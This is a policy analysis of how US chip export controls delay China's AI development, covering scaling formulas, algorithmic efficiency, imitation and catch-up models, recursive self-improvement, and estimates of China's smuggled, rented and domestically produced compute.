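The estimate of 12-fold growth rests largely on data from before 2024, and progress has probably sped up since. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that progress on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, became 90% faster starting in April 2024.

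Turning that into a value of G requires knowing how the index relates to compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which an index of this kind rises by a roughly fixed amount each time compute doubles. On that basis, a 90% acceleration raises ln G by 90%, which takes G from 12 to about 110 and cuts the delay from losing half the compute to 1.8 months. This probably overstates the lasting change, because some of the acceleration came from the move to reasoning models, which developers can make only once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that this move was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute but made models much more expensive to run.

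In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss that 13 of its models had reached after pretraining, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This speedup shouldn't be put straight into the delay formula. If the scaling law stayed the same, it would make ln G at least seven times as large. Growth of 12-fold a year would become 12⁷-fold, or about 36 million-fold, which isn't credible, and twofold growth would become 128-fold.

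So the more likely explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had been progressing slowly and then caught up. gw (2026), a LessWrong user, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its technical problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used compute it already had. Some of the faster progress may last, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, which published the analysis by Cotra and colleagues, who thinks that much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it.

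A growth rate of 12-fold a year therefore looks too low for the past two years, and 50-fold is not extreme. At these rates, a restriction that halves the rival's compute sets it back by about two or three months.

### Whether better software can replace lost compute

The formula treats algorithms as one more source of growth that a restricted rival keeps. Some critics of export controls go further and argue that better software can make the restriction pointless. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, base this argument on Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent trained the model on H20s, the weaker Nvidia chips that the rules then allowed, and it outperformed other leading open models of the time on several benchmarks.

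Tencent got more out of the H20 in several ways. Its model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training used 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, which saves time and memory. Software divided the model among many chips and reduced the time they spent waiting for one another. The H20 also has more memory than the common version of the H100, the faster chip that the rules kept out of China. Memory often limits how large a model a developer can train. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a rule based on a chip's speed becomes less effective as software improves.

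Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a Chinese company could train a strong model on permitted chips, but weak evidence of how much the restriction delayed the company. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but its arithmetic speed, which matters most for large training runs, is only about 15% of the H100's. A run that would take 10,000 H200s 17 days would take 10,000 H20s nearly four months. A company limited to H20s can use more chips, if it can get them, or wait longer.

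*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why efficiency gains help a developer with little compute reach a given capability without necessarily helping it catch up. The gains have an access effect, which makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which opened it to people with much smaller budgets. The gains also have a performance effect, which lets a developer train a better model on the same budget. Large developers benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead and keep discovering new capabilities first.

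A method that doubles everyone's efficiency brings each capability forward by the same amount for both sides, so it leaves R unchanged in the delay formula. Most of Tencent's methods were of this kind. Google introduced the 16-bit number format, and Microsoft developed the software that divided the model among chips. To reduce its lag through software, China would need methods that American developers lack or are slow to adopt. At 12-fold growth, an exclusive method that doubled efficiency would shorten the lag by 3.3 months.

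Secrecy can also help the leader. Pilz and colleagues observe that frontier developers now publish much less about their methods and can afford to hire many of the best researchers. If the leader has twice the rival's compute and secret methods that make it twice as efficient, it has four times the rival's effective compute, and the rival lags by 6.7 months instead of 3.3, with only half of that lag due to the shortage of compute.

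RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) answers the software argument differently. It expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year but still supported the controls. It argued that a country short of compute can protect its main training run, as a single developer can, but will have fewer leading companies, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. It added that the controls might also hold back individual models more as training runs grew. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, along with more energy and harder engineering.

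RAND makes a convincing case about the controls' effect on China's AI industry, but concedes part of the critics' point. If developers protect their largest training run and cut everything else, an R based on the total compute they lose is too high for their best model. Running fewer experiments may still slow later models, so the delay could appear one or two model generations after the shortage.

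### When algorithms need compute

Algorithmic improvements may also be a poor substitute for compute because many of them work best at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes. For the smallest training runs, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a combined factor of about eight. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the total gain was a factor of about 3,360.

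The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of the larger gain, measured logarithmically. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. The estimate extrapolates a long way from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. It implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year, not 2.83-fold. That lowers total growth from 12-fold to 8.6-fold and raises the delay from losing half the compute to 3.9 months.

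The consequences could be larger if a rival short of compute can't make full use of new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. When T is smaller than A, capability equals T², and better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute. A restricted rival then has to wait for its physical compute to recover. If that grows 4.1-fold a year, losing half of it costs 5.9 months and losing nine-tenths costs 19.6, as in the first row of the table.

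The truth probably lies between this extreme and the simple formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation for the experimental results: researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because they were already scaling up compute. Chinese developers who expect a long shortage have a reason to look for methods that work well with less compute. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues point out that an innovation that helps only at large scale can look unpromising in a small test. A developer with little compute could miss it, though it could still copy the method once a developer with more compute had shown that it worked.

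### Diminishing returns and the value of a lead

A lead of a given number of months may also be worth less over time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year, with one that spends $1,000 on each model. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The frontier developer's advantage in loss grows for about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because each further increase in compute removes less of the remaining loss.

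The same calculation applies to a leader whose compute grows 12-fold a year and a rival whose compute grows 6-fold. The gap in loss between their models peaks after about three years, when the rival is 10 months behind. After six years the rival is 20 months behind, but the gap in loss is a quarter below its peak. Diminishing returns therefore reduce how much better the leader's model is, at least when loss is the measure, but they don't shorten the rival's delay.

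Other measures behave differently. Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers from the earlier study, show that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. If ability instead rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute, a rival with half the compute always stays behind by that same amount. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

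Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two programmers who use AI. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Once models almost never fail at pieces of that size, this programmer has little reason to pay for the best one. The other wants the model to work alone for as long as possible, and will keep gaining from a stronger model. This difference can arise even if both use the same two models. In the paper's illustration based on METR's data, the gap in the length of task a model can complete keeps growing, while the gap in success on tasks of a fixed length closes.

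Pilz and colleagues conclude that for capabilities with an upper limit, compute controls delay a rival but don't hold it back permanently. This is most relevant to dangers that depend on a threshold, such as whether a model can guide a novice through the main steps of making a weapon. A lasting advantage is more plausible where the two sides' models compete directly. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, in which a slightly faster system can win most of the profit, and some kinds of military competition may be similar.

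These results apply to the long run. The gap may widen for years before it closes, and it closes only if the rival benefits from general progress in chips and algorithms. A restriction that also cut the rival off from that progress would keep the gap open longer.

### How companies divide a country's compute

National totals can mislead because each company that trains models has only part of its country's compute. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the group's scenario of an AI race, in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expects those shares to change little through 2027. At 12-fold growth a year, a fivefold gap implies a lag of nearly eight months if each country puts all its compute into one project.

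But American compute is spread over many companies. According to the AI Futures Project, Google has about 15% of the world's compute and OpenAI between 5% and 10%. In the scenario, China gathers 10% of the world total into a single national project, while the leading American company's share rises to between 15% and 20%. The leading American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's. By the formula, that is a lag of 2.0 to 3.3 months, at the short end of the group's forecast. The lag would be three to six months if effective compute grew only four- to fivefold a year, which is close to the growth of physical compute alone.

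Without such a merger, dividing compute among companies can widen the gap. The AI Futures Project puts DeepSeek's share at barely 1% of the world total. Google's 15% share is 15 times as large, which gives a predicted lag of 13 months, well over the three to six months in the project's scenario. However, neither company uses all its chips to train its best model, so total holdings alone don't determine the lag. The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of concentrating compute. Competing companies may try more ideas than one national project would, and a government that moves chips to its favored developer takes them away from other users.

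The AI Futures Project doubts that China could make up the difference with more researchers, because algorithmic secrets leak quickly between companies and countries, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent, which AI researchers might one day supply, speeds up progress only 25-fold, so it expects two to four times as much talent to make almost no difference. This may understate the effect, since four times the talent would nearly double the speed of progress if the benefit follows a power law through the same point. The argument about leaks is stronger, because American developers could copy much of what a larger Chinese workforce discovered.

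*Why America Wins* also roughly estimates the effect of the restrictions themselves, as opposed to China's total lag. It suggests that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and that these companies were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together these figures imply that American companies were buying about 6.4 times as much compute, which put Chinese companies nine months behind at 12-fold growth. If the controls affected only the price, R was 1.6 and they caused 2.3 months of that lag, while lower spending caused the other 6.7 months.

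R would no longer be this small if developers could not get enough chips at any price, as may have been happening since the rental rule of November 2026. Chinese companies may also have spent less in 2025 because the controls left them with worse chips to buy. If so, the restriction also accounts for part of the 6.7 months.

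## Catch-up models and whether a delay lasts

The delay formula in the previous section leaves out how one side's progress affects the other's. A rival that falls behind may decide the race is no longer worth running, or it may speed up because it has more of the leader's work to copy. How long a delay lasts depends largely on which effect is stronger.

### Races in which a lead discourages the follower

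Economists first modeled races for patents, in which the winner takes the whole prize. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* how a tiny head start can settle such a race. Two firms work on the same invention, and a firm's chance of success in any month rises with its experience. The prize is large enough to cover one firm's research but not both firms'. The leader will be the first to reach the point where it expects a profit from continuing even if its rival continues too. The follower would still expect a loss at that point, so it would quit. Because it can foresee this, it quits at the start, even though it might have been lucky and won.

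The argument fails if the follower can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues add a preliminary discovery that either firm might make first, so the follower may stay in the race hoping to make it. The effect is similar when firms are slow to learn of each other's progress, because a follower can pull ahead before the leader notices and responds.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, model races that depend on both luck and strategy. In their main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. By this logic, a compute restriction would slow a rival both by taking away chips and by making the race look less winnable. But an experimental test of the model, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, gave it only limited support. Leaders did not invest more than followers close behind them, and the race did not approach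 a monopoly as the gap widened.

China is also unlikely to be discouraged from competing. The follower in these models quits because it expects to lose money, but the Chinese government has reasons other than profit to stay in the race.

### Races in which the follower imitates

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries with two firms, in which the laggard must draw level before it can take the lead. One successful innovation is enough to draw level, however far behind the laggard was. Firms have the strongest reason to innovate when they are level, because moving ahead lets them escape fierce competition. A little imitation therefore usually speeds up growth by making firms level more often, while a lot of imitation removes the reward for innovating.

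This model and Harris and Vickers's both imply that a wide lead can slow the leader. In a related result, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that when developing a technology risks a disaster that would end everyone's profits, two competing firms push it at least as far as a monopolist would. A government that wants its companies to have room for caution may welcome a slower leader, but one that wants the largest possible lead should count the slowdown as a drawback.

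A lead is more likely to last when the winner takes most of the prize and the follower can't learn much from the finished product. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography comes close to this, since a company can't learn how to build one of ASML's machines just by owning one. AI models are easier to imitate. Researchers publish some methods and carry others to new employers, and a competitor can train its own model on a stronger model's answers. A company in second place can also still earn money, because a model a few months old remains useful to most customers. AI might still reward the leader, mainly because better models can speed up the research that produces their successors.

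### How long a follower needs to catch a halted leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for catching up by imitation. In its simplest version, the follower's speed is a + δG. Here a is the constant rate at which the follower advances through its own research, δ is the share of the remaining gap it closes each month through diffusion (the spread of the leader's methods), and G is the gap in capability between the leader and the follower.

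Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting G to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, measured in months of the leader's normal progress, and is moving at the leader's speed when the leader halts. It would catch up in six months if it kept that speed, but it slows as it gets closer because less is left to copy. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgment that catching up would take about 12 months. That implies a u of about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's initial progress and closes about 13% of the gap each month. The follower closes 4.1 months of the gap in the first half-year and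 the remaining 1.9 in the second.

The 80% share is calculated from the assumed lag and catch-up time rather than measured, and it is sensitive to both. If catching up still takes 12 months, diffusion accounts for 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

### Why diffusion limits the delay

Leaders do not usually halt. If the leader advances at a steady speed ν, the gap changes by ν − a − δG each month and settles at

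G* = (ν − a) / δ

The follower speeds up when the gap is wider than this, because it has more to copy, and slows down when the gap is narrower. So a delay from a temporary restriction fades after the restriction ends. Suppose the restriction increases the lag from six months to nine, and the follower's own research then returns to its old speed. Half of the extra three months disappears in about five months, and only 0.6 months remain after a year. In the scaling formula, which has no diffusion, the follower would stay three months further behind.

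A permanent restriction changes the long-run size of the gap by an amount that depends on how research speed varies with compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed, so halving the follower's compute slows its own research by 29%.

We also need to know how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and the 80% figure is probably too high for China. In Gan's full calibration, which puts the share at 81%, the follower's own research produces as much as the leader could with 1.7% of its compute. That corresponds to an almost 60-fold compute gap, far above the sixfold gap that Rhodium Group forecasts for 2027 without stricter enforcement. Gan also tries a follower whose own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed, which would take a little under a fifth of the leader's compute. Diffusion then supplies 41% of the follower's progress. This version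 fits Rhodium's forecast better, provided that both sides use compute equally well.

The table applies the formula for G* to both versions. It shows how many months the gap settles at if the leader keeps a steady speed.

| Change for the follower | Diffusion supplies 80% at first | Diffusion supplies 41% at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Half the research compute | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| A quarter of the research compute | 6.8 | 10.3 |
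| No research of its own | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| Half the diffusion | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Losing half its compute adds less than half a month to the lag of a follower that relies heavily on diffusion, and 2.5 months to the lag of one that relies on it less. The second figure is not far from the 3.3 months that the scaling formula gives at 12-fold annual growth. Neither follower's lag can exceed the value in the "no research" row, however severe the restriction, as long as diffusion continues at the same rate.

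That condition may well fail, because copying takes compute too. Distillation is a form of training, and a developer that learns of a new method still has to test it and build a model with it. Gan's diffusion term does not depend on the follower's compute. If halving compute also slowed diffusion by 29%, the more dependent follower's lag would rise to 9.1 months instead of 6.4. The amount of compute imitation requires is therefore one of the most important unknowns in estimating how long a chip restriction's effects last.

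### Chips compared with security and measures against distillation

In Gan's full model, research speeds up as models improve, and compute doubles every six months. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving diffusion, which Gan uses to represent better security for algorithms, adds 2.9 months. Gan represents hardware restrictions simply, as changes to the follower's own research. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months, and cutting its research speed by a quarter adds 1.5.

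The roughly two-to-one advantage that these results seem to give security is based on changes of unequal size. Halving the growth of research capacity has no effect on the first day, and after a year it leaves the follower with only 29% less capacity than it would have had. In the constant-speed version, a 10% cut in diffusion and a 10% cut in the follower's own research each add about 0.6 months. The balance depends on the starting lag. If the follower is eight months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, a small cut in its own research gains twice as much time as an equal cut in diffusion. With a lag of four months, the research cut gains half as much time as the diffusion cut.

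Diffusion matters more when the leader keeps moving, as the table shows. A follower closing in on a halted leader has little left to copy and must close the rest of the gap with its own research, while a moving leader keeps producing new things to copy. So in an ongoing race, better protection of algorithms and limits on distillation could widen the lead more than a proportionally similar chip restriction.

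It is much less clear that anyone could halve diffusion, and Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of any of these measures. Chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, whereas methods can leak in many ways. Preventing distillation means watching or limiting the customers of a commercial product. But better security, unlike chip restrictions, would not give Huawei the customers that Nvidia loses. The two kinds of measure also work well together, since a rival short of chips depends more on copying, and a rival that can't copy needs more chips for its own experiments.

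The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that slower American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

### When both sides pause and compute keeps growing

Gan mainly studies an agreement under which both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. The capability gap stays fixed, but both countries keep installing chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could advance. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The leader would have that long to discover the breach and restart.

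Monitoring has to deter cheating without costing more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery within the catch-up time makes cheating no better than complying. If the catch-up time is w months, inspections must be able to uncover a breach at a rate of 0.383/w per month. The two governments' gain from the agreement justifies paying for a rate of at most 0.056 per month, so the catch-up time must be at least 6.9 months. It falls below that in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last until month 31.8.

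The dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, but the mechanism suggests that chip restrictions could also help the agreement last. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement fails in month 10.9. Slowing the follower's compute growth should have the opposite effect and leave more time to respond to a breach. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, too fast for the agreement to work even at the start.

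### How a compute lead could feed back into research

So far the leader's speed has not depended on its lead. Recursive self-improvement could change this. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes the feedback with the equation

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of the algorithms and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human research labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI does 90% of research tasks, each remaining one gets ten times as much human labor. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

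Compute runs experiments and also raises f, because automation increases with effective compute, C × S. Suppose the leader has twice the rival's compute and has automated 90% of its research tasks, while the rival has automated 80%. If the two are otherwise equal and we assume, only for this example, that α and ζ are both 0.5, the leader's algorithms improve twice as fast as the rival's. More experiments and more automation each contribute a factor of √2.

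In METR's equations, when AI has automated nearly everything, 1/(1 − f) is proportional to effective compute raised to a power v. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(αv − β). If αv is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next by more than the rising difficulty slows it down, so the feedback sustains itself and progress accelerates even without more chips. If αv is smaller, progress slows unless compute keeps growing.

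As AI development accelerates, a lag of the same number of months comes to represent a much larger difference in capability. Acceleration does not by itself lengthen the lag, because a rival with the same compute and methods would go through the same acceleration some months later. In Gan's model, development at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering (0 on a capability index) to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field (1). At the beginning, a six-month lag amounts to 0.06 on the index. At the end, a rival still six months behind would be at about 0.29, a gap of 0.71. If the rival also has less compute, it goes through the acceleration more slowly and the lag itself grows.

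### What could hold the feedback back

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 25-fold speedup. They imagine a company with 30 AI researchers for each human one, all as good as its best human researcher and working 30 times as fast. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in labor. But with the same chips, each day's worth of work has only a thirtieth of the compute. Drawing on informal polls, they guess that researchers would progress at 40% of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute, and at about 22% with a thirtieth. The gain from faster work is then 30 × 0.22, or about 7-fold. They multiply this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for higher quality, then lower the result because copies of one model share the same blind spots. Their final estimate is 26, with a range from 8 to 139.

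The evidence for this estimate is thin. One of the polls had six respondents, and another of Kokotajlo and Lifland's methods gave a 417-fold speedup, which they rejected as too high. Still, the estimate shows how experiments can limit the progress of even a very large research staff.

We can also use the guess about compute to estimate how much a restriction slows a rival. If a rival with a tenth of the compute keeps 40% of its speed, then one with half keeps 76% and one with a fifth keeps 53%. These figures apply to human researchers, whose number does not depend on chips. AI researchers run on chips, so a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute could run only about a fifth as many of them, and would also have only a fifth of the compute for experiments. The same compute gap should therefore matter more once AI does most of the research. This is probably the best argument for keeping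 a compute lead until then.

More researchers may also duplicate one another's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that a second factory doubles output, but a second research team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Doubling all research inputs therefore may not double progress, even after AI has replaced human researchers.

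Diminishing returns could end the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, gives particular weight to research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In its fastest scenarios, taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more compute. Lifland estimates a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

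Leaks would limit the lag even if the leader accelerated. In Gan's formula, with diffusion at 80%, doubling the leader's speed more than doubles the capability gap at which the follower settles, but the lag, measured in months at the leader's new pace, rises only from 6.0 to 6.8. This assumes that the follower still absorbs 13% of the gap each month. It might absorb less if the leader kept its strongest models for internal use, since outsiders could not distill them.

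### How much AI has sped up research so far

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work in 2026 vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up their coding by about 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole. The update's own estimate is 2x.

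Employees' impressions are weak evidence of how much faster research has become, and coding is only part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that even making coding 100 times faster would make AI research only about five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. So a fourfold speedup in coding could lead to a much smaller speedup in overall progress.

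Forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates earlier. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Redwood Research had previously expected a slowdown, but its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) thought a model, at least one below the frontier, might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, though not in 2026. Rhodium Group wrote in December that models could not yet build their successors without people but might be getting close.

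### Decisive lead or gradual advantage

The argument that this feedback could make a lead decisive starts from compute, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* notes that a software feedback loop would not have to wait for factories, so it could move very fast. On this view, the months in which AI takes over AI research matter far more than any others, and a rival even half a year behind might not catch up before the leader used its advantage.

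According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang and others who oppose tighter controls see recursive self-improvement as one more step in AI's normal development. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, cites some observers who regard the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but denies that automating AI research is enough to produce superintelligence. If these views are right, the leader speeds up gradually, the follower keeps copying, and a restriction adds a few months to the follower's lag only while it stays in place.

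The speedups measured so far are modest, which fits the gradual view. But they are little evidence against the other view, because a feedback loop that later becomes very strong would also start small. We would learn more if a leader's research kept accelerating while its compute stayed roughly constant, or if a follower fell further behind while it still had access to the leader's models.

The two views have different implications for when to lift a restriction. At the diffusion rates in the table, if a restriction ended a year before AI took over AI research, only a fifth to somewhat under half of the extra lag it created would remain when that happened. Someone who expects a decisive period in 2028 therefore has little reason to support a restriction that ends in 2027.

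## Chip counts and the growth of home production

To estimate how much delay a restriction causes, analysts first need to know how much compute it takes away, and nobody publishes that number. They add up China's chips using company accounts, court cases, trade statistics and reports about factories. They know some parts of the total fairly well, but their estimates of other parts could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

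### Adding up China's compute

Most recent chip counts are in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 with the same arithmetic speed as the H200 but less memory. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing its speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Nvidia's B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, and Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, about half of one. This leaves out memory and software, and Huawei's software is weaker than Nvidia's, so its chips probably do less in practice than these figures imply.

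Legal imports are the easiest part to count. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the halt of April 2025, or only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts another 790,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia designed for China and sold there until the October 2023 rule. Counts often leave out the weaker chips that US rules still allow. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have been buying Nvidia's workstation chips for simpler AI work and have ordered more than 2 million of the next model, though Beijing may not let them all in.

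China's home production of AI chips is uncertain. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations) reports that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's output for that year at 800,000, four times the Commerce Department's forecast, and expects 1.5 million in 2026.

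Part of the difficulty is that some chips designed in China are made abroad. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 that the controls should have stopped. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contains two, so these were enough for almost 1.5 million chips. Other Chinese designers still use foreign factories. China Money Network puts the 2026 supply from all Chinese designers at 3.5 million chips, about 1 million of them made overseas. The November 2026 rule could reduce that overseas supply because it makes foreign foundries more cautious about such orders.

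Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted by the end of 2025. Some of those may never have reached China, but most smuggling probably goes undetected. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two approaches. Scaling up the alleged cases to allow for undetected ones gives about 530,000, and estimating the size of the Chinese market for such chips gives about 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows the detection rate. A 10% rate would imply eight times as many smuggled chips as an 80% rate.

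Newer evidence suggests a larger total. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags*, an article by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The equivalent number would be higher if many of the chips are Blackwells, which do more arithmetic per watt.

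Nanos and colleagues also find at least $11 billion of such trade in public statistics for 2026. In the largest case on Epoch AI's list, buyers paid $2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $11 billion would buy 620,000, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates for all earlier years combined. But the statistics cover all kinds of servers, and Nanos and colleagues infer from the high price per unit that many contain AI chips.

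Estimates of rented compute have the widest range. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is the most that Chinese companies could be renting, and the true figure is probably close to the lower bound if press reports are accurate. Individual contracts can greatly affect the total. According to China Money Network, Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 processors from Oracle in South-east Asia. If those are Blackwells, the contract provides about 230,000 H100-equivalents.

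The most recent total comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which estimates that Chinese companies will have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 (reported in 정 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*). About 24% of that is rented abroad and 22% is smuggled, or roughly 1 million each, which leaves about 2.5 million for legal imports and home production. The smuggled amount is consistent with the 1.5 gigawatts that Nanos and colleagues report. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented, if the trend before the November rule had continued. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, about 65% of the 2027 total would be on American-designed chips.

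ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, made an earlier attempt to check such totals. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the supply and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The next day, a second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million. But the second analyst already knew the first result and says the method involved a good deal of guesswork, so the close agreement adds only a little confidence.

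If the rental rule ended all large-scale renting and companies found no substitute, China would have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million, according to IFP's figures. The ratio of the two gives an R of about 1.5, or a delay of just under two months at 12-fold annual growth. The loss is much greater for some companies. 정 reports that Moonshot AI expects the interval between its main models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses its overseas compute, and that Zhipu has had trouble finishing a model it had planned to release in November.

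### Why published ratios differ

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from threefold to almost fiftyfold, and both figures can be right. They differ mainly because some compare stocks, meaning all the chips each side has, while others compare flows, meaning the chips each side makes in a year. China's stock includes chips that its own factories didn't make, such as H20s, smuggled chips and Huawei chips with TSMC dies. Suppose one side has 60 units of compute and the other has 10, a sixfold gap. If they add 60 and 2.4 units in the next year, the gap in flows is 25-fold, but the gap in stocks rises only to about 9.7-fold. A restriction on new chips therefore takes several years to have its full effect on the stock.

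Counting chips instead of measuring their performance also makes the gap look smaller. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. (It also prints 4.8 million for China, but the components add up to 4.6.) Of the Chinese chips, 1.9 million were H20s or similar, which together had less arithmetic performance than 300,000 H100s. The projection also assumed deliveries that Washington later halted, and it left out smuggled and rented chips.

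Even a ratio based on performance depends on the numerical precision used. Blackwell chips are especially fast with 4-bit numbers, which older chips do not handle natively. IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would produce 21 times as much compute as China in 2026 at 8-bit precision, and 49 times as much at 4-bit. The 4-bit figure is more relevant to running models than to training them, because developers still do much of their training at higher precision.

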